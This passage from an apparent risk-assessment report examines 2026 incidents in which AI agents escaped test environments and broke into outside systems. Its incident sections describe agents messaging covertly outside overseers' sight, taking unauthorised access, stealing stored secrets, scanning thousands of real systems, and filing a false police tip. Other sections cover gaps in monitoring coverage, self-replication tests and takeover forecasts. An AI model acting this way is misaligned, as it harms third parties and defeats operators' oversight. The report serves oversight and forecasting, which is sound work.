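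| Retrain the model without rewarding success at any cost | Little change | Attacks fall sharply | Depends on where the aim came from |

AISI's July runs are a partial version of the first test, and they are evidence that bad instructions are not the only cause. Outside testers could run the second test cheaply by giving Trajectory Labs' task to two groups of agents in a sealed environment, one told never to stop and one allowed to report failure. If both groups attacked equally often, the order never to stop would matter little. If only the group given that order attacked, operators could prevent many incidents by changing their instructions.

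Only a developer can carry out the third test on its own models. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed something similar, in which independent researchers would rerun the models from an incident and search the training data for similar behaviour. The most thorough investigations would also involve removing parts of that data to see what changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. By then the developer may well have released a successor, and testers would have to measure propensity again.

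## Checking the safeguards of the developer and the operator

A full investigation takes months, which is too long to wait before running each new model, so an assessor also has to ask what would stop an agent whose inclinations are still unknown. That depends on the developer, which trains and tests the model, and on the operator, which deploys it.

### Five questions to ask

| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
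|---|---|---|
| Can the system reach the internet, and who decided that? | A named person approved the access for this task, and someone else tested that nothing more is open | "We told the model it had no access" |
| Does anyone check fictional targets against real addresses? | Staff look up every invented name, or use names reserved for testing that nobody can register | "The names are obviously made up" |
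| Who watches, and how fast? | Automated monitoring covers every run that uses tools and alerts a person within minutes | "We review a sample of the logs" |
| Who may stop a run? | Whoever is on call, without asking anyone, and the run stops by itself if nobody responds | "The team that needs the results" |
| Who must hear about it outside the company? | The owner of the affected system, by a fixed deadline | "We decide case by case whether it was an incident" |

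An assessor should ask for a demonstration of a safeguard when it takes little effort. For example, trying to open a public website from the test machine takes a minute and would probably have exposed the fault behind the Irregular cases below.

An operator with a few agents cannot staff a security team around the clock, but it can limit which sites and credentials its agents use and turn on protections that the developer supplies. For example, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI recommends this mode to customers, so an assessor should ask whether the operator uses it.

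### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had at least four chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents on an internal service for downloading software packages. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, although OpenAI had not intended them to communicate. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both problems around that time, but the activity continued for another month.

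A rule to stop the run whenever agents made unauthorised contact with each other would have made more difference at this point than at any later date. The research model behind most of the July attack was then in training, and OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication had increased over one of its training runs. Wiping the message board in July probably did not remove what the model had learned from using it.

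On 26 May, OpenAI agents working on an unrelated research task used exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if it had checked which sites its agents were accessing, it could have warned Hugging Face about the credentials more than six weeks before the attack.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to something probing its research network. Responders traced the probing to a hacking evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

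OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for its most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June, because the responders already had an innocent explanation, that the hacking was part of an approved test. The rule works only if responders treat an action outside the assigned target as a real alert, even during an approved test. If they had done so, the run would have ended two weeks before the break-in.

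The package service failed late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the software flaw to its maker the next day. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board, which one team had seen in May and the on-call staff in June. The responders repaired the software without recognising a two-month pattern of agents trying to get out. One named person who received every report about the service could have recognised that pattern.

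OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. A different rule would have required OpenAI to show evidence of containment before the restart. OpenAI ran that kind of check in the autumn, when it had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. The same exercise in July, when the defences were weaker, would very likely have found weaknesses too.

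OpenAI then noticed nothing for eleven days. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. By the time a security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a better rule could only have reduced the damage to OpenAI itself. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between the alert and then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* points out. Pausing the runs within 30 minutes of the alert would have stopped them about two hours before that theft, if responders had known which runs to pause.

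*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but OpenAI wrote "could have" in the technical report it published the same day.

### Would the normal safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on the products it sells would have flagged the attack. Its filters for dangerous cyber requests would have marked the agents' work as unsafe. OpenAI also applied Auto-review to records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual scaffolding and instructions reduced its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

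All of these results are OpenAI's own, some are preliminary, and several come from replaying an incident it had already studied. OpenAI used hindsight to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. An assessor should also ask for the false-alarm rate, because staff who get hundreds of false alerts a day will stop reading them.

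A flag also has to lead to action. OpenAI's tool flagged the agents on 27 June, and the run went on.

The hundredfold reduction applies to a model inside ChatGPT's scaffolding, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model may benefit much less. Even the full reduction would not be enough at a large scale. If one run in a million ended in an intrusion, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten intrusions in every billion runs. Gemini agents, which run on another developer's model, attacked Epoch AI's website even though their built-in safeguards were on.

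Testing an AI system's full capability requires turning off its filters, but monitoring can stay on because it doesn't block anything. The lack of monitoring in July is therefore harder to excuse.

### One contractor, four developers

Developers also depend on the safeguards of the firms they hire. Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup with roughly 45 employees (The Indian Express, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*), builds practice networks and instructs models to attack them. In tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, it mistakenly left internet access open. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson calling the three cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular now counts Google's case as part of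 the same issue.

In some tests, a second oversight made the open connection worse. Irregular's exercises used invented company names, at least one of which belonged to a real website. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026), which retells Anthropic's account, describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company and got into its database. An OpenAI model also hacked a website that shared its fictional target's name. Looking up the names would have prevented these break-ins, but not one by another Anthropic model. When that model could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 real systems and broke into a company's application.

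Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs had led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six, so reviewing a sample is a poor way to monitor for break-ins.

When developers share a contractor, their failures tend to happen together. If four developers each have a 5% chance of a containment fault in any year, and the faults are independent, all four will fail in the same year about once in 160,000 years. If all four instead rely entirely on one contractor with a 5% chance of a fault, they will fail together about once in 20 years. Sharing also has advantages, since the chance of at least one failure in a year falls from about 19% to 5%, and one repair can protect everyone. But clean records at four developers with the same contractor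 are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The contractor may also be the only party that knows how far a fault has spread. Irregular says it told the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, and Google was the last to disclose, about seven weeks later. Irregular would not tell Martin whether other clients were affected, and its account of 14 August gave no total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the firm of "marketing spin". Developers' contracts could require a testing firm to tell every client, and every owner of an affected system, as soon as it finds such a fault.

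### What OpenAI has changed since July

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it also began to require monitoring of written reasoning during all training and evaluation with tools.

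OpenAI is also addressing the agents' persistence by rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

The August measures did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

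Training without live internet access is probably the most important of these changes. If the restriction had been in force in June and had worked, the Medicare intrusion could not have happened, whatever the agent was inclined to do. But OpenAI intends to keep it only until it considers its safeguards adequate. The restriction may also postpone some of the risk, since customers want agents that use the web, and a model may now first encounter live websites when employees or customers start using it.

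According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI also reported that the exercise in which its agents tried to break out revealed no easy way for them to get online without its monitors noticing. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. The company has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, presumably at considerable commercial cost. An internal advisory group and a board committee "may" examine these decisions, so it is unclear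 whether they must.

### Whether anyone independent has checked

METR and Redwood checked part of OpenAI's monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. Each placed one researcher inside the company, with access to its code, documents and some technical staff. They estimated that the monitoring system could cover only about 75 to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found flaws that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

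The researchers assessed the system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, so their figures are a poor guide to its coverage today. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. The security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired, validated key findings about the July incident, but that does not show whether the reforms work.

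The public also knows less than OpenAI about what the researchers found. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. A regulator or a large customer should ask for the full report and for a second visit to test the monitors OpenAI uses now.

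## Estimating how likely an incident is and how soon

OpenAI's new safeguards have probably lowered the risk, but no independent party has measured by how much. Anyone planning for 2027 still needs an estimate. To make one, a forecaster has to specify the kind of incident and the period, and decide in advance what would count as proof.

### Questions that someone can settle

In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence. Mullin also said he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. Investigations have since pointed to a router installation at the regulator, a software bug at the bank and a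 shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. If a forecasting question had asked whether officials blamed AI, somebody could have used that one interview to argue for "yes".

The prediction-market question *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires an official report, or coverage by a major news organisation that clearly relays officials' findings. It excludes cases in which a person meant to cause a major breach. But it runs until the end of 2045, which is too long for anyone setting next year's budget. Its standard of proof is also too strict for small incidents, many of which are public only because the developer admitted them. For these, the developer's admission should be enough, because a company has little reason to report an intrusion that never happened.

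Excluding directed attacks matters even more, because if every case of malicious use counted, the answer would be "yes" by the end of the first week. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is more than two a day, and those were only some of the accounts it banned.

A question about minor incidents could read:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, will an AI agent gain unauthorised access to a computer system in a country where the agent was neither developed nor run, without anyone having chosen the victim or ordered an intrusion? The answer is yes if the developer, the operator, the system's owner or a government agency publicly confirms it by 31 December 2027.

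For severe incidents, the standard of proof should be higher:

> Will an AI agent cause a major disruption abroad in 2027 without any person having chosen the victims or ordered an attack? The disruption must interrupt an essential service for at least 24 hours, or disrupt the work of at least 50 organisations, in countries where the agent was neither developed nor run. Essential services are electricity, water, hospitals, payments, transport and telecommunications. The answer is yes if, by 31 December 2028, a government agency, court or official inquiry in an affected country publicly states as a finding, not just a suspicion, that the agent caused the disruption.

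The thresholds of 24 hours and 50 organisations are arbitrary, but they prevent later arguments about what "severe" meant. Both questions use the date of the intrusion and allow time for late discovery, since several of the 2026 cases took more than three months to become public. The Medicare intrusion would have met the first question's conditions, but the Hugging Face attack would not have, because nobody has shown that any affected machine was abroad.

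Some cases will still be unclear, such as when an operator's careless instructions could be read as an order to attack. *Long list of AI questions* suggests leaving these to a "resolution council", a group of people who agree in advance to judge them.

### Base rates

The simplest method assumes that the future will resemble the recent past. If incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of at least one is

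P = 1 − e^(−rate × time),

where e is about 2.718. Three independent minor cases in six months make a rate of 0.5 a month. Over the next six months that gives 0.5 × 6 = 3 expected cases, and P = 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%.

The figure of three comes from grouping the known incidents by cause, so that one bad training run counts once however many victims it had. The 95% is the chance of another minor incident anywhere, but the sample question is about one abroad. Only one of the three causes, OpenAI's web-research runs, certainly reached foreign systems. The countries of most of the other victims aren't public, and the estimate for an incident abroad depends on how many of them were foreign.

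| Causes that reached a victim abroad in six months | Chance of at least one more in the next six |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99% |

Even if three is the right number, chance could have made it higher or lower than the true average. Three observed cases are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 per six months, which puts the chance of another within six months anywhere from 46% to almost 100%.

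The estimate also depends on the starting date. The known cases look frequent when counted from spring 2026, when they begin, but counting from January 2025 spreads the same three causes over 23 months and lowers the chance for the next six months to 54%. Spring 2026 is also a debatable starting point, because Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* says researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had reported unauthorised attempts at cryptocurrency mining by December 2025. However, the agents of early 2025 were much weaker, so counting from January 2025 probably understates the rate.

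The record is almost no help in estimating the risk of severe incidents. Nobody reported an undirected level 4 incident in the seven months from May to November 2026. If the true rate were r a month, the chance of seven months without one would be e^(−7r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.43. So at 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as 0.43 a month, and at that rate a severe incident within the next six months would be 92% likely.

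Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but their reasons must come from outside the seven-month record. When a record contains no events, statisticians often start from a neutral assumption about the rate and update it with the data. One common choice (the Jeffreys prior) gives a 27% chance of a severe incident in the next six months. Another, which treats all rates as equally plausible, gives 46%. Both use the same seven months without a severe incident, so the difference comes entirely from the starting assumption.

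### What distorts the count

Most incidents probably never reach the public. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government, collects cases in which AI systems appear to evade control or pursue goals their users did not intend. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory has recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026 and believes the true number is higher, because it relies on people posting about them on X. Most of this year's posts came from software developers. The owner of an old government database is much less likely to notice an agent in it, let alone post about it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues write that policymakers also "currently lack an empirical basis" for assessing directed attacks.

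The 1,600 cases include more than intrusions, though, so their total can't be used as an intrusion count. In one, an Australian gym member's agent removed someone else from a class waiting list to give its user the place. Shorter lists have the same problem. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* includes among its "breach incidents" a false homicide tip that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police, which was a deception rather than a break-in.

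Public attention can also create a trend in recorded incidents. According to the Hindustan Times, the observatory's rate of 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, but June was a quiet month. The 30 days to 7 August also included the news about Hugging Face, when far more people were looking for this kind of behaviour.

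After July, researchers also searched for older cases. DoNews' *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article, notes that the findings on the German wiki appeared on 4 September and those on RubyGems on 11 September. Counting by date of disclosure would therefore show a surge in September, months after the activity itself. It is better to count by date of activity and treat the latest three or four months as incomplete.

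Those latest months look different so far. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes Meta's Muse agent reading employees' private Signal messages, and two of xAI's Grok Bot agents making 31 attempts in five days to get into apps on staff accounts at a security company. These agents misused, or tried to misuse, access on their own users' side. Gemini agents did attack a stranger's website in October, but that case does not clearly meet the sample question's conditions either. Even if the record were complete, two months without a qualifying case would be weak evidence of improvement, because at a rate of 0.5 cases a month there is a 37% chance of seeing none in two months.

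Changed safeguards are the best reason to expect a lower rate. The clearest cross-border cases happened when models had live internet access during training, and OpenAI now trains its models without it. Suppose the old rate would have produced three incidents in six months. If new safeguards across the industry prevent two thirds of them, the chance of at least one falls from 95% to 63%. If they prevent nine tenths, it falls to 26%. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, and customers are also running more agents, which could raise the rate.

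### Extrapolating capability

In the second method, a forecaster picks a test as a proxy for a dangerous ability, measures how fast models are approaching a passing score, and extends the trend to estimate when they will reach it. This method doesn't need data on past incidents.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published for Anthropic on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether AI models could copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Small models, with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), could already do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them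 to do the same by the end of 2026.

This forecast is unusually easy to check, because in January anyone with access to the test can run the best small models on it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the test network was simple and that the researchers had removed some security measures, so a pass would still be some way from a real outbreak. Zhou and Freeman add that small self-replicating models "may be possible soon after", but that claim can't be scored because it has no date.

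They also expect such a program to spread slowly, taking days to double its numbers. If it doubled every three days, it would need about 21.5 doublings, or roughly nine weeks, to grow from one device to 3 million. For comparison, four conventional botnets (networks of hijacked devices that obey a remote attacker) had together infected more than 3 million devices when American, German and Canadian authorities moved against them in March, according to DoNews. Nine weeks is enough time to notice the outbreak but not necessarily to stop it, because no single machine controls the rest.

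The most likely source would be a criminal who launched the program on purpose, but neither sample question would count that because it would be a directed attack. More generally, a capability trend covers only one of the six conditions for an undirected incident, so it can be used to predict when models will be able to do something, but not when they will do it.

The method also needs a test that resembles the feared event. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the cyber tasks that models can complete would be about 2.4 times as long in six months. No test shows whether such a gain would turn an attack on one company into an attack on thousands, so forecasts of that rest on judgement.

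### Forecasts by named people

The most quoted forecast comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In an essay, after describing the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face, he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". In the full sentence, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, he puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He published the essay on 12 September 2026, according to Franzen's (2026) *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, so the window runs from March to September 2027.

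Headlines tended to drop the conditions on Amodei's forecast. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes the passage before the forecast, in which he imagines a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment". If developers make their models less misaligned, the forecast no longer applies. He also wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so a September 2027 without one would not prove him wrong. He never defined a takeover. In an earlier essay, he wrote only that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind" the cyber risks of Mythos Preview.

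Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, gave her personal view in late August. She thinks that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents "will likely be capable" of a covert, persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company. She finds it plausible that such agents could then draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and eventually take control, but she gave no date for this. She also wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The 50% describes how large the jump felt to her, not the probability of a takeover. Her forecast could be right without any cross-border incident, because a deployment that stayed inside the company would have no foreign victim.

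Sceptics have focused on whether AI agents could take over the entire internet. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet is a network of networks, with no central switch and millions of routers from different makers running different operating systems. John Thickstun of Cornell University doubts that agents could get the computing power they would need. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that an ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs a model. The developer of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and someone has to pay for the computers that run an open one.

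Zhou and Freeman's experiments partly counter the argument about computing power, because a model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of the nine types of cheap hardware they tried. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, suggests in Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that an agent could also rent machines from a cloud company, and that whoever was paying might not know it was there. Neither reply addresses Misra's point about diversity. A small model on a television box would also be much less capable than the models that broke into Hugging Face.

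Misra has another objection, which matters more for ordinary incidents. He calls the security of OpenAI's test environments "extremely lax", and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne attributes the Hugging Face attack to negligence rather than to a super-capable AI going rogue. If they are right, the number of incidents will depend more on how careful companies are than on how capable their models become. This argument is strong, but OpenAI's August reforms did not prevent another escape in September, so even a company under intense scrutiny can struggle to stop being negligent.

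Many of the sceptics accept that a smaller incident could do serious damage. Gary Marcus doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, but thinks they might knock out connections in one region by hacking a power station. Moshe Vardi of Rice University worries most about an industrial disaster caused by an out-of-control AI. Views like theirs are more relevant to the severe sample question than the argument over whether agents could paralyse the whole internet.

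Many of these forecasters have something to gain. Anthropic sells AI models and is campaigning for slower development, and alarming forecasts may help with both. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, sees "vendor exaggeration" in Zhou and Freeman's post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says the likelihood of models spreading on their own is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed." But financial interest doesn't explain every opinion. Among the security executives Sabin interviewed, those at Doppel and Ivanti took the danger from swarms seriously, while those at Expel and iVerify doubted Amodei's scenario.

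### Forecasts by crowds, and which of them can be scored

Forecasting platforms publish probabilities, but rarely for the exact event this report covers. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters put the chance at about 0.5%, and the answer was no. That outcome fits a forecast of 5% or 10% almost as well, so it is little evidence that 0.5% was accurate.

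A broader Metaculus question, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In January 2025 the median of 135 forecasters was 75%, or about 18% a year if the risk is the same in each of the seven years to the end of 2031. In October 2025, traders on another prediction market with similar thresholds, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, put the chance of such an incident at 8% by the end of 2025, 25% by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027. This implies a chance of about 18% during 2026 and 27% during 2027, assuming in each case that none has happened before that year.

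The two sets of figures agree fairly well, but they are a poor guide to level 4 cyber incidents. Both questions cover every kind of AI failure, including medical errors and financial crashes, which biases the figures upward for this purpose. Both were also asked before the incidents of 2026, which probably biases the figures downward.

Two vaguer predictions are also worth checking against events. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic was privately warning officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks "much more likely in 2026". State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* reviews its own prediction that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first NATO or UN emergency debate on AI security.

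| Forecast | Period | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|
| dschwarz and will_aldred: AI cyberattack costing over $1 billion, 0.5% | Before 2025 | Yes, it did not happen |
| State of AI: emergency debate at NATO or the UN | No date given | Not yet fulfilled at State of AI's last review |
| Axios: large-scale attacks "much more likely" | 2026 | Barely, since it sets no threshold and "more likely" fits any outcome |
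| *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*: 25% | By end of 2026 | In January 2027 |
| Zhou and Freeman: small models match GLM-5.2 at replication | By end of 2026 | In January 2027, on the same test |
| Cotra: agents capable of a covert rogue deployment | By about end of February 2027 | Only if developers let outsiders test for it |
| Amodei: swarm capable of taking over the internet | March to September 2027 | No, unless he defines a takeover and how to test for it |
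| Metaculus: 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, 75% | Before 2032 | By January 2032, or earlier if it happens |

Amodei's forecast would be testable if he specified, for example, how many devices would be hijacked and how long they would have to stay hijacked despite attempts to recover them. Numa Dhamani of iVerify similarly told Sabin that the more useful question is what "take over" means in practice.

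### A range for each severity level

The ranges below are judgements. They cover publicly confirmed, undirected cross-border incidents at or above the given level. The level 2 figure for January to June is the answer to the first sample question, and the level 4 figure for the whole year is the answer to the second.

| Level | January to June 2027 | All of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: contact without access | 90–98% | 97–99% |
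| 2: access without harm | 60–85% | 85–97% |
| 3: disruption or theft at one organisation | 25–50% | 45–75% |
| 4: many organisations, or an essential service | 1–5% | 3–12% |

Level 1 is close to certain because failed attempts on foreign sites were common in 2026 and volunteers now search for them. The probability would be even higher if outsiders could always tell whose agents were responsible.

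The base-rate formula gives 63% to 95% for level 2, depending on how many of the known causes reached victims abroad. The range here is lower because OpenAI has taken its training offline. The reduction is small because other developers, testing contractors and customers still run agents on the open internet, and old, badly maintained systems like the Medicare portal remain easy to enter.

The Level 3 estimate is based on two cases, Hugging Face and RubyGems, and nobody has shown that either crossed a border. If about half the victims of such incidents were abroad, there would be roughly one cross-border case every six months at the old rate. Assuming that better safeguards prevent between a third and two thirds of these cases gives the 25–50% in the table.

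The level 4 range is low mainly because an agent trying to find an answer gains little from shutting down a hospital. The most likely route to such an incident is probably an accident with software that many organisations share. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used providers to have a global impact. The diversity that protects the internet as a whole does not protect the customers of one supplier. The Hugging Face agents altered a private code repository, and AISI's agents tried to plant harmful code in a real open-source project. These near misses make an estimate below 1% hard to defend. The range is higher for the full year partly because models will probably be more capable by the second half. The record so far does not rule out figures three times higher or lower. A takeover of the entire internet in 2027 would be much more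 extreme and seems well under 1% likely.

If the estimates included directed attacks, levels 1 to 3 would be practically certain and level 4 would probably be several times more likely, because some attackers want that kind of disruption.

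## Estimating how much damage it could do

A minister or an insurer can do little with a 3–12% chance of a level 4 incident in 2027 without an estimate of what the incident would cost. The number of organisations that share a weakness limits how many can be harmed, and the speed of the intrusion determines how many it reaches before they repair or disconnect their systems. An intruder that only reads files leaves the victim's business running, but one that deletes files or breaks something by mistake can stop it, and the cost then grows with each day of recovery.

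### Three expensive incidents

No undirected AI incident has cost enough to serve as a yardstick, so the best comparisons are two attacks by people and one accident.

The NotPetya malware spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, the delivery company FedEx about $400 million and the shipping company Maersk about $300 million. Early totals were much lower. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review* gives one security firm's count of $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by late 2017. The six largest corporate losses now on public lists add up to only about $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion is an estimate of damage outside those six companies.

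WannaCry, which the American and British governments blame on North Korea, had struck a month earlier. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries by copying itself through a Windows flaw. Microsoft had released a fix two months before, but many owners had not installed it. The risk-modelling firm Cyence estimated losses of up to $4 billion. British hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, a harm that is hard to measure in dollars.

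The third case had no attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected machines. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand, which took days.

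| Incident | Origin | Estimated loss | Why it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Directed attack | $10 billion | A hijacked software update, then automatic copying inside company networks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Directed attack | Up to $4 billion | Automatic copying through a flaw that many owners had not fixed |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Accident | $5.4 billion at the Fortune 500 alone | A trusted supplier updated its customers' machines automatically |

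None of these cases required anyone to work on victims one at a time. The AI agents of 2026 mostly had to work on each victim separately, which is one reason they reached so few.

### How NotPetya crossed borders

The attackers took over the update servers of a small Ukrainian software firm. Its accounting program was widely used in Ukraine for filing taxes, so foreign companies with offices there had installed it too. The next update those offices received included NotPetya.

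NotPetya copied itself from the first computer across the office network. It used a Windows flaw and also passwords it found in the memory of infected machines. The passwords let it reach even computers that had every fix installed. Many multinational companies had few barriers between their Ukrainian offices and the rest of their internal networks, so the malware spread through those networks to headquarters in other countries.

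The British and American governments attributed the attack to Russia. Russia denied it and pointed out that Russian computers had also been infected (Fortune, 2018). That is a weak defence, because malware that copies itself can easily spread back to the country that released it. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describe the spread beyond the original target as inadvertent (Liberty Street Economics).

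The damage then spread to companies that NotPetya did not infect. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption to customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

An AI agent could cross borders by the same route. If it entered a multinational company's local office and moved through the internal network, it could reach a dozen countries without targeting any of them. An assessor should therefore ask how well a company has separated its national networks, as well as where its headquarters are.

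### A worked estimate

A rough estimate of the direct loss multiplies four figures:

loss = organisations reached × share disrupted × days of disruption × cost per day.

Suppose an incident reaches 10,000 organisations and disrupts 20% of them for five days each, at a cost of $100,000 per organisation per day. That is 2,000 organisations and 10,000 lost days, for a total of $1 billion. All four inputs are invented. The daily cost is what a company with about $36.5 million in annual revenue would lose if it made no sales while it was down.

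The table changes one figure at a time and keeps the other three as they were.

| Figure changed | Lower value | Loss | Higher value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations reached | 1,000 | $100 million | 100,000 | $10 billion |
| Share disrupted | 2% | $100 million | 80% | $4 billion |
| Days of disruption | 1 | $200 million | 20 | $4 billion |
| Cost per day | $10,000 | $100 million | $1 million | $10 billion |

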